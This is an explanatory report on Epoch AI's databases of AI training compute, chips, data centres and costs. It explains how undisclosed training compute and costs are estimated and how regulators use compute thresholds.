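# Epoch AI's compute and model datasets as shared evidence for AI governance

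## What Epoch AI is and what its databases record

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects public data on how much computation AI developers use to train their models, which chips they use, where their data centres are and what it all costs. Anyone can download its databases for free. Governments, international bodies and think tanks use them, partly because AI developers publish few such figures themselves. The oldest and best known database lists 3,731 AI models by Epoch AI's count in November 2026, the earliest from 1950. Its most cited column gives each model's training compute.

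### Training compute

To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits the training data. Each multiplication or addition used in these adjustments is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures speed. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, which makes it easy to forget that 10^26 is ten times 10^25.

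Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at just under 2×10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit number format, the specification that Epoch AI uses as its yardstick. Real training runs fall well short of the peak. At an assumed 40% of it, one H100 would need about four years to perform 10^23 FLOP, and a cluster of 100,000 would need 21 minutes. The same cluster would need about 35 hours for 10^25 FLOP, two weeks for 10^26 and nearly five months for 10^27.

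Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, took about 8×10^23 FLOP to train. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26, or some 600 times as much. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six.

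Outsiders want to know a model's training compute for several reasons. Developers have to buy or rent the chip time, so compute tracks a model's cost. It also loosely tracks capability, since larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, though better algorithms let later models do more with the same compute. Developers also have to decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before a run begins, so they can know the approximate figure before there is a finished model to test. This appeals to legislators because a duty can take effect before release. At least three governments have written a compute threshold into their rules.

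| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk | Adopted 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers | Signed September 2025 |

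At growth of five times a year, the largest models cover the distance between the European and the American figure in about 17 months.

None of these governments had its own historical series, so officials who wanted a trend line had to use one that someone else had compiled. The companies held the numbers, and before the executive order of October 2023 no major jurisdiction required developers to report them. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, explained that the organisation collects the data because, by default, a few people close to the technology hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a "limited and delayed view".

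### From volunteers to an institute

Epoch AI began as a group of volunteers who came together in 2021 to gather details of hundreds of machine learning models from published sources, according to its *Making sense of AI*. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning", the 2022 paper that resulted, describes how the growth of training compute changed over time. In the first era, before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in step with general improvements in computer chips. In the second, the era of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), the doubling time fell to about six months. The third began in late 2015, when companies started training models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models of the time.

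That paper led the group to become an organisation in April 2022. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* named a founding team of seven and gave the organisation's aim as supporting AI strategy and improving forecasts of "transformative" AI, meaning systems that affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. By the time of Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, it had 13 people, equivalent to nine full-time posts. It was not a separate legal entity, so Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, holding its money and running its administration.

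Epoch became an independent American nonprofit, with its own board, in early 2025. Epoch AI (2026) reported that it ended that year with 21 full-time staff, having spent $5 million (70% more than in 2024) and raised $10.3 million. This is very small for an organization whose figures appear in the work of governments. The databases are also only part of its staff's work; they write reports, build and run tests of AI models, and take on paid research.

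Epoch AI's stated mission has changed since its founding. In the 2022 report, it said it wanted to "enable better governance"; in its current mission statement, it promises data "neutral to any specific agenda". Its director has said that the organisation makes no official policy recommendations, that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI is good for society, and that they may share their own views. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three employees to start Mechanize, which aims to make data for automating work.

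Sevilla uses compute thresholds as an example of what neutrality permits. Epoch might estimate how many developers a threshold would cover and point out that keeping that number small will require raising the threshold. That statement is factual, but a legislator who already wants a narrow law would find it hard to distinguish from advice.

### The databases

In June 2024, Epoch AI announced that it had opened a public data hub with two collections, one of over 800 notable models and one of over 180 large-scale models. By late 2026 the hub had more than a dozen collections, and most of the new ones cover chips, buildings and money. All the collections have a Creative Commons Attribution licence, so anyone may copy, adapt and republish the data, including commercially, as long as they credit the source. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) offers the model table as a single file that Epoch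 updates daily.

Each row in the **AI models** database describes one model. The row for Llama 2 70B lists its developer, release date, number of parameters (70 billion), training compute, training hardware (1,000 Nvidia A100 chips), training time (1,728 hours) and training cost (about $1.1 million in 2023 dollars). It also includes a grade for how confident Epoch is in these numbers and a notes field showing the calculations. Epoch AI calls Llama 2 "one of the best-documented recent models", and most rows are much less complete. Of the 3,731 rows, 2,377 give a parameter count, 1,429 give training compute, 225 give a training cost, and 63 give the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieved.

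Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* dataset covers over 180 AI chips. A chip qualifies if a developer has used it to train a notable model or a major cloud provider rents it out for machine learning. Epoch also adds other chips that manufacturers clearly built for machine learning, but it excludes ordinary processors. The entry for the 40-gigabyte A100 lists its release date (May 2020), price ($15,000), power rating (400 watts), speed in each number format, and the models in Epoch's database that were trained on it. Most of the data comes from manufacturers' data sheets, so this dataset is probably the most reliable in the collection.

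**GPU clusters.** Each of this database's 482 rows describes a large installation of AI chips at a given date. For Frontier, the US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Epoch AI lists 37,632 AMD chips, 40 megawatts of power and a hardware cost of about $620 million. It also converts Frontier's computing speed into 7,283 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed, so that readers can compare clusters built from different chips. In the public version, Epoch removes the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, because it feared that owners would take information down once American think tanks began citing it. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* estimates that the database covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. Epoch has now retired the database.

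**Data centres.** Its replacement, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, tracks sites through satellite images, building permits and company statements. It began with 13 large sites in the United States and by November 2026 covered 96, most of them American, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Each site has a main row and a series of dated rows. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, the row for 24 March 2026 shows two buildings in operation and about 255,000 H100-equivalents. By November, Epoch AI estimated that the site had just over a million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $31 billion. Coverage is far better than for the clusters, but uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for 3 December 2026 was 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

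**Chip sales.** Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei delivered each quarter, along with their total computing power, cost and power draw. The series starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. The estimates are based on earnings reports, analysts and the press, and most of the 90% ranges span a factor of about two. When the database opened in early 2026, the running total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Over the following months, Epoch added companion databases on who owns the chips, which developers use them and which countries they end up in.

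The **AI companies** database covered 11 companies as of December 2026, with 74 revenue reports, 60 funding rounds, 51 staff counts, 51 usage reports and 14 records of spending on compute. Each row records a single reported fact with its date, source and a confidence label. One row from September 2026 puts OpenAI's revenue at a rate of $50 billion a year. In a note, Epoch AI explains why it preferred that figure to earlier press reports of nearly $70 billion, which came from an attempt to count revenue that OpenAI's cloud partners kept. Epoch AI has no formal criteria for including companies, and it leaves out Alibaba, for example, because it lacks data.

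Epoch also keeps collections of benchmark scores, models trained on biological data, and opinion polls on AI use. Since 2026, it has kept a daily archive of the job advertisements that Anthropic and OpenAI post.

### Which models count

Epoch AI has minimal requirements for including a model in its database. There must be reliable documentation that the model exists, a component that learns, and evidence that it was trained. The database therefore includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine, but excludes a theoretical work on neural-analog reinforcement systems because it involved no training. When a developer offers a model in several sizes, Epoch prefers the version that used the most compute.

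Epoch's staff find new models through a weekly automated web search and their own reading of the news. Prominent releases should appear within days or a couple of weeks, but obscure ones can take months. Epoch does not claim that the list is complete. Coverage is thorough for language and vision models since 2018, weaker for audio and other specialised fields, and thin before 2010, with only 215 entries from that period as of June 2026.

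Epoch marks three overlapping groups within this large and slightly haphazard list, and nearly every published trend or count refers to one of them.

A *notable* model meets at least one of these criteria: more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, historical significance, or a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Staff may also include other models they judge comparably important. In November 2026, 1,128 models qualified. The criteria have changed over time, which affects comparisons with older counts. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* gave a citation threshold of 1,000, and the database's main web page still gives that number. The cost threshold is designed to rise with the cost of the most expensive model, so once any model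 has cost more than $100 million, a $1 million model no longer qualifies on cost.

Epoch AI labels a model *frontier* if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. (Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields has "top 5" instead, apparently left over from an earlier rule.) The label applies to 138 models, which keep it even after larger models are released. A frontier model from 2015 therefore still has the label, although its training compute is far below every threshold in the table above.

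A *large-scale* model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. This threshold is fixed, so the group grows as training runs get larger, from over 180 models in June 2024 to as many as 521 in November 2026. The second figure is an upper bound because Epoch's field for this group, "possibly over 1e23 FLOP", also includes models that may have crossed the threshold. Both the frontier and large-scale labels depend on training compute, so when a developer has published no figure, Epoch has to estimate one, or at least judge how large it could be, before classifying the model.

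## How undisclosed training compute is estimated

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure into its database. Developers of the largest models almost never publish it. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and only one of those figures came directly from the developer. Epoch AI based the rest on other evidence, some of it weak.

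| Main basis for the entry | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figure | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Parameters and training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Chips and training time | 3 | GPT-4 |
| Benchmark scores | 7 | GPT-4o |
| Remarks about cost or scale, or a mix of evidence | 5 | Mistral Large |
| Comparison with other models and the developer's resources | 10 | Sora |

For eight of the last ten, Epoch gave no number at all, only its judgement that the model was probably over the line.

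### Counting operations

A language model learns from text that the developer has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token requires two rounds of arithmetic. In the forward pass, the computer runs the token through the model to predict what comes next. In the backward pass, it calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction.

Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition during the forward pass, so the pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice that. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the computer has to find two things for each layer of the network: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass.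 Two plus four makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. The formula leaves out the compute used to change the parameters, because developers usually add up the corrections from a large batch of text and apply them all at once.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So its training compute was roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

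The short formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a passage. That computation grows with the length of the passage. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the short formula with a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1. Most of the training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used passages of 131,000. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the short formula was about 6% too low, a small error compared with the others in estimates of training compute.

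The shortcut of multiplying parameters by tokens by six is less accurate for some older and smaller models. For the original transformer of 2017, the ancestor of today's language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Multiplying that by three, and then by 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, gives 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut would give 9.6 × 10^18, more than a third too high, because about 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables, which involve no arithmetic. For image networks, the shortcut would give too low a figure because they apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture, so Epoch counts connections instead of parameters.

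A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters that each token passes through belong in the formula. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, entering the total would overestimate its training compute tenfold.

Epoch AI prefers this method whenever it has enough information. The arithmetic is sound, so almost all the error comes from the inputs, and the number of tokens is usually the least reliable one. Anyone can count the parameters of a model they can download, but the amount of training text is known only if the developer discloses it. Epoch AI notes that some developers say only "trillions", which could mean two trillion or twenty trillion.

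### Chips and time

An estimator who knows little about the model may still know something about the machines. In that case:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is low because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other chips to finish their part.

Epoch's standard example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took "roughly 2500 V100-days". The V100 is an Nvidia chip. OpenAI did not give the number format, which matters because chips run faster on shorter numbers. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, since a large company training a large model in 2020 would have wanted the speed. Nvidia's data sheet lists a top speed of 125 × 10^12 operations a second for that format. Epoch would normally have assumed that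 the chips ran at 30% to 40% of their top speed, and it chose 30% because the V100 reaches that speed only on calculations of certain shapes. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Meta reported both the chip-hours and the training tokens for Llama 2 70B, so the two methods can be checked against each other. The notes in Epoch AI's *Records* list 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of about 312 × 10^12 operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 40%, that comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting operations gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 9% higher.

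The same row also lists a utilisation of 41.9%. This was probably calculated from the compute estimate rather than measured, so it cannot be used to confirm that estimate. Dividing 8.1 × 10^23, a figure between the two estimates, by the chips' peak output over those hours gives exactly that percentage.

The size of the training cluster gives a rougher check on the count of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. A cluster of that size would need 89 days to perform the operations at 30% utilisation, 67 days at 40% and 54 days at 50%. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the count is at least believable.

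A wrong guess about utilisation usually causes only a modest error. Epoch AI's early evidence included figures of 25% for GPT-3, 56.5% for Google's LaMDA and as much as 75% in tests on a single chip, and Epoch AI now treats 30–50% as typical for large runs. An estimate that assumes 40% will be off by at most a third if the true figure is in that range. An unknown number format can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on a single V100 but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's fast 16-bit circuits, and Epoch AI says this could change the estimate by a factor of four.

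The large errors come from not knowing how many chips ran or for how long. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, but it based that figure on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up since. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague".

Sometimes Epoch has only a model's training cost to work from. For Mistral Large, it divided the known cost by a cloud provider's rental price to get the chip-hours. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which let Epoch narrow the training compute only to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

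### Working back from test scores

If a developer has disclosed neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch can estimate training compute from the model's scores on standard benchmark tests, a method it calls imputation. Compute loosely tracks capability, so the scores give some idea of how much compute the developer used.

Epoch AI starts with models whose training compute is known, such as the Llama 3 family, and collects their scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then uses the curve to look up how much compute a typical model would have needed to reach the new model's score. It takes the median of the results across benchmarks. This method gave estimates of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If Epoch AI knows something about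 the developer's hardware, it may combine that with the benchmark estimate.

The estimate assumes that the new model is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve. If better algorithms or data have made it more efficient, the estimate will be too high. To limit this problem, Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It did not use them to estimate training compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others and had probably benefited from further progress. Epoch also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do a lot of extra computation while answering a question, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute.

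The S-shape also makes estimates imprecise near the top of the curve, where a model gets almost everything right. There, a difference of a point or two in the score can correspond to a very large difference in compute. Using many benchmarks helps, as long as they aren't all nearly solved.

In Epoch's own check, imputed figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figures for GPT-4.5 suggest that the error can be larger for a model bigger than those used to fit the curve. The imputed value was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit numbers, the smallest cluster and shortest run would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly double the imputed value, and the largest cluster and longest run would give 5.7 × 10^26. Both estimates are uncertain, though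 Epoch says it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the compute.

Researchers who study how benchmark scores depend on compute also have to exclude models whose compute was imputed from their scores, because including them would make the analysis circular. The database has a field for the estimation method, so users can filter these models out.

### What counts towards the total

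Epoch's training compute figure covers the final training run that produced the released model. This includes pre-training, when the model learns from a large body of text, and post-training, when the developer refines its behaviour. If the developer started from an existing model, the figure also includes the compute used to train that model. A small company that briefly fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B therefore gets an entry of more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it used by Meta to train the original model. Epoch records the fine-tuning compute in a separate column, and it left such derivatives out of its list of models above 10^25 FLOP to avoid counting the same compute repeatedly.

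Training compute excludes experiments, failed attempts and abandoned versions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Training compute therefore reflects the finished model much more than the effort of inventing it. Leaving experiments out is also practical, because developers seldom report them.

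Until recently, post-training added little to a model's total training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), this 100-to-1 ratio was normal until about September 2024. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which they improve through heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch could only assume that post-training took between 1% and 30% of the underlying model's training compute.

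Reinforcement learning makes both direct methods less accurate. The model has to generate each attempt before learning from it, and the usual formula omits the forward passes this takes. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program that learned by playing against itself, choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it only 10^11. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. The hardware method includes generation, but chips run far below their peak while generating text. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning (their appendix has 1–10%, which shows how little anyone outside the companies knows). If an estimator applied the usual 40% to chips that ran at 5%, the estimate for that phase would be eight times too high.

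It is also hard to decide where one model's training ends and another's begins. When a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one, Epoch leaves open whether the small model's total should include the compute used to write the text, or even to train the large model. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate text that other developers could reuse, because they see such text as a dataset like any other. They acknowledge, however, that recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that raise a model's capabilities and should therefore count. For distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one's outputs, they think the developer should count the compute the large model uses during this process but not the compute used to train it originally.

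Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, as does the Joint Research Centre study, although a chip can do several 8-bit operations in the time it takes to do one 32-bit operation.

### Confidence grades and the GPT-4 estimate

Because the evidence varies so much, Epoch grades most entries. Until 2024 it defined the grades in words, based on how many assumptions it had made. In June 2024, as Epoch AI's *Changelog* records, it redefined them as ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

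| Grade | Within a factor of | What an estimate of 10^25 would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | Llama 2 70B |
| Likely | 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | MedBERT |
| Speculative | 31 | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 | GPT-4 |

These ranges extend by the given factor both above and below the estimate, so the top of a Speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

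Epoch grades each entry according to which inputs it had to assume. If the developer reported everything, the entry is Confident, and it usually stays Confident if only the utilisation is missing. If more is missing, the entry is Likely. If Epoch had to supply plausible ranges for basic facts such as the hardware and the training time, the entry is Speculative. One grade covers the training compute, the parameter count and the dataset size, and it reflects whichever is least certain, so an entry with a poor grade may still have a good compute figure.

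GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the best-known Speculative entry. OpenAI did not report the hardware or the length of the run, so Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on other people's reports of them. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Patel and Wong that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives Epoch's estimate of the duration as 90 to 100 days. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s would perform about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days, so Epoch's figure implies a utilisation of about 33%, which is ordinary for a run of that size.

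The reported details are consistent with each other, but that doesn't make them true. If they are right, GPT-4 exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at any normal utilisation: 30% gives 1.9 × 10^25 and 50% gives 3.2 × 10^25. For GPT-4 to fall below the threshold, the reported chip-days would have to be more than twice the real number. Taken literally, the Speculative grade allows for a much larger error, with a range from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch has also been inconsistent about how uncertain it is. Its documentation uses GPT-4 to illustrate the Speculative grade, but its list of models above 10^25 FLOP calls the same estimate "low-precision" and keeps "speculative" for weaker cases.

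Other entries depend on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Inflection, an American start-up, said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the earlier Inflection-2, and the new model did better on a range of tests. Epoch assumed that Inflection-2.5 had taken at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and entered 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This assumption was reasonable, and it moved the model from just under the European threshold to exactly on it.

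### The same formulas for regulators

In a study commissioned by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, Erben and colleagues advise on where to set the AI Act's compute threshold and how to put it into practice. They describe the same two direct methods as Epoch, calling them parameter-based and hardware-based. This agreement should not count as independent support for Epoch's approach, because Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, is one of the four authors and the study compares the methods on 23 models from Epoch's database. The two methods' estimates for those models differ by a factor of 1.4 on average.

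Epoch prefers to count operations, because an outsider has to guess the utilisation, while Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation. A developer can measure its own utilisation, and it can report chips and hours without revealing how it built the model or how much data it used, which companies guard more closely. The hardware method also counts all computation on the developer's own machines, whatever the training technique. However, it cannot easily separate one technique from another, so it works badly if the law excludes some of them from the total.

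They propose that developers report by both methods. A large gap between the two results would alert the regulator that a developer had left something out or made a mistake. Developers would not need to give detailed accounts of techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total unless the regulator asked for them. They also suggest using benchmark scores to identify models that merit a closer look because they perform unusually well for their declared compute.

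The main text of the study recommends the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) as the official number, but the annex, which is meant as model guidance, uses the harmonic mean. The choice changes the result by about 1% when the estimates differ by a typical factor of 1.4, but with a large gap it could decide whether a model is covered. If a developer reported 5 × 10^24 by one method and 2.5 × 10^25 by the other, the geometric mean would be 1.1 × 10^25, just over the European threshold, and the harmonic mean would be 8.3 × 10^24, just under it. A gap that large ought to be investigated before the estimates are averaged.

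Erben and colleagues also warn that both methods give approximate results even when the developer does the calculation, because software and hardware details affect how many operations the chips actually perform. They suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

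## How training costs, chips and data centres are measured

Chip-hours are the main input to estimates of both training compute and training cost. To estimate cost, an analyst multiplies the chip-hours a training run used by a price per chip-hour. Choosing that price is harder, because renting a chip usually costs more per hour than using one the developer owns, and the cost of an owned chip depends on how quickly it loses value.

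### The cost of a training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, start from the purchase price of the hardware. They take the price of one chip, multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.23 to cover the network that joins the servers. They then reduce this value for each year before the run begins. Computing power per dollar had been improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so they assume that year-old hardware is worth about 72% of what it cost. Finally, they charge the run with the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. This is the amortised cost:

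amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

Dividing chip-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts them to chip-years. The 0.322 is the yearly rate at which value falls (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). Cottier and colleagues then add the cost of electricity. They assume that Nvidia hardware draws 75% of its rated power on average, allow for cooling, and apply the average industrial electricity price.

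The simpler alternative is to multiply the chip-hours by a cloud company's rental price. Large customers negotiate discounts, so Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year commitment, even for developers who probably rented for less time. This method gave cost estimates about twice as high, on average, as the other method.

Estimates of training cost can differ widely, as they do for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an international research project released in 2022. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips and reported using 1,161,261 chip-hours. The A100 cost about $15,000 when it came out in 2020, and training began in March 2022, about 19 months after the first chips would have reached buyers.

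| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per chip, with server and network | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| **Purchase price of the cluster** | $30,600 × 384 | **$11.8 million** |
| Value per chip when training began | $30,600 × 0.60 | $18,400 |
| Loss of value during training | $18,400 × 132.6 chip-years × 0.322 | $0.79 million |
| Electricity | 880,000 kWh × $0.08 | $0.07 million |
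| **Amortised cost** | $0.79 million + $0.07 million | **$0.86 million** |
| **Rental cost** | 1,161,261 hours × $1.71 | **$1.99 million** |

(The server factor is 1.66 because Cottier and colleagues had a specific figure for the A100. They give the amortised cost as $0.8 million in one place and $900,000 in another.)

The purchase price is nearly 14 times the amortised cost because the run occupied the machines for only about four months. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price at $800 million and the amortised cost at $40 million, so two correct figures from the same paper can differ by a factor of 20. Someone asking who can afford to enter the business needs the purchase price, while the amortised cost is more useful for judging whether a model can pay for itself.

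All these figures are rough. For models trained on Nvidia chips, the 90% range is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for amortised cost and 0.5 to 2 times for purchase price. Google's own chips, TPUs, were harder to price because Google had never sold them. Cottier and colleagues put them at about $5,000 per chip for each generation, midway between an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip.

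The estimates of cost growth are more reliable than those of cost itself, because the error from a method that is consistently too high or too low largely cancels out of a growth rate. Among 41 models that had been in the top ten by training compute at release, amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The choice of models affected the growth rate more than the choice of costing method did, and leaving out models trained on TPUs raised it to about 3.

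Chips made up 44% of the average amortised cost of a final run, the rest of the servers 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. For these models they also counted the experiments leading up to the final run, and staff made up 29–49% of the total, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. The staff figures involve a lot of guesswork. OpenAI credited 284 people on GPT-4, and Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor had spent a fifth of full-time work on it, at a yearly cost of about $330,000 for a full-time employee. They also assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests a much higher multiple, although their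 estimate covers the whole company rather than one model.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It got the same result using a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and using depreciation plus electricity. This agreement is some evidence for the hourly price but not for the number of chip-hours, because both calculations use the same uncertain chip-hour figure.

At the 2024 paper's growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's cost data up to July 2026 and finds that the record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That would put it at about $400 million, whereas the 2024 paper's rate would have taken it to about $740 million. Cost growth may have slowed, or the most expensive recent runs may be missing from the data, since Epoch has a training cost for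 only 225 models. Single runs are a small part of what the largest developers now spend. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### Chips and the H100-equivalent

Estimates of compute, cost and power all use the hardware database, and each of its three main columns needs some care. Nvidia normally advertises a peak speed that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Epoch halves that figure because most work doesn't use the shortcut. The prices come from scattered reports, and big buyers often pay less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes a 15% discount for all buyers, although it cites reports of about 33% for Microsoft and close to 50% for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The power column gives the rating of the chip alone.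 A data centre draws roughly twice as much per chip, because the other server components, the network and the cooling also use power.

To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch divides the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. This measure is much more informative than a count of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which has the TPUs manufactured for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because more of them were of a newer type.

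The H100-equivalent reflects only a chip's arithmetic speed on paper. A chip running a finished model often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under American export rules, with about a seventh of the H100's computing speed, so a thousand H20s count as roughly 140 H100-equivalents. Yet Pilz and colleagues report that the H20 performs about as well as the H100 on some of this work because its memory is fast. The unit can also overstate a chip's usefulness. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak speed than the H100, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis found it less useful for large training runs because of its software. Chinese chips may have the same problem.

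In November 2026 Epoch introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and for communication between chips (Epoch AI, *AI chips*). By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Anyone using H100-equivalents to judge how many AI agents the world could run would have underestimated the growth by almost half.

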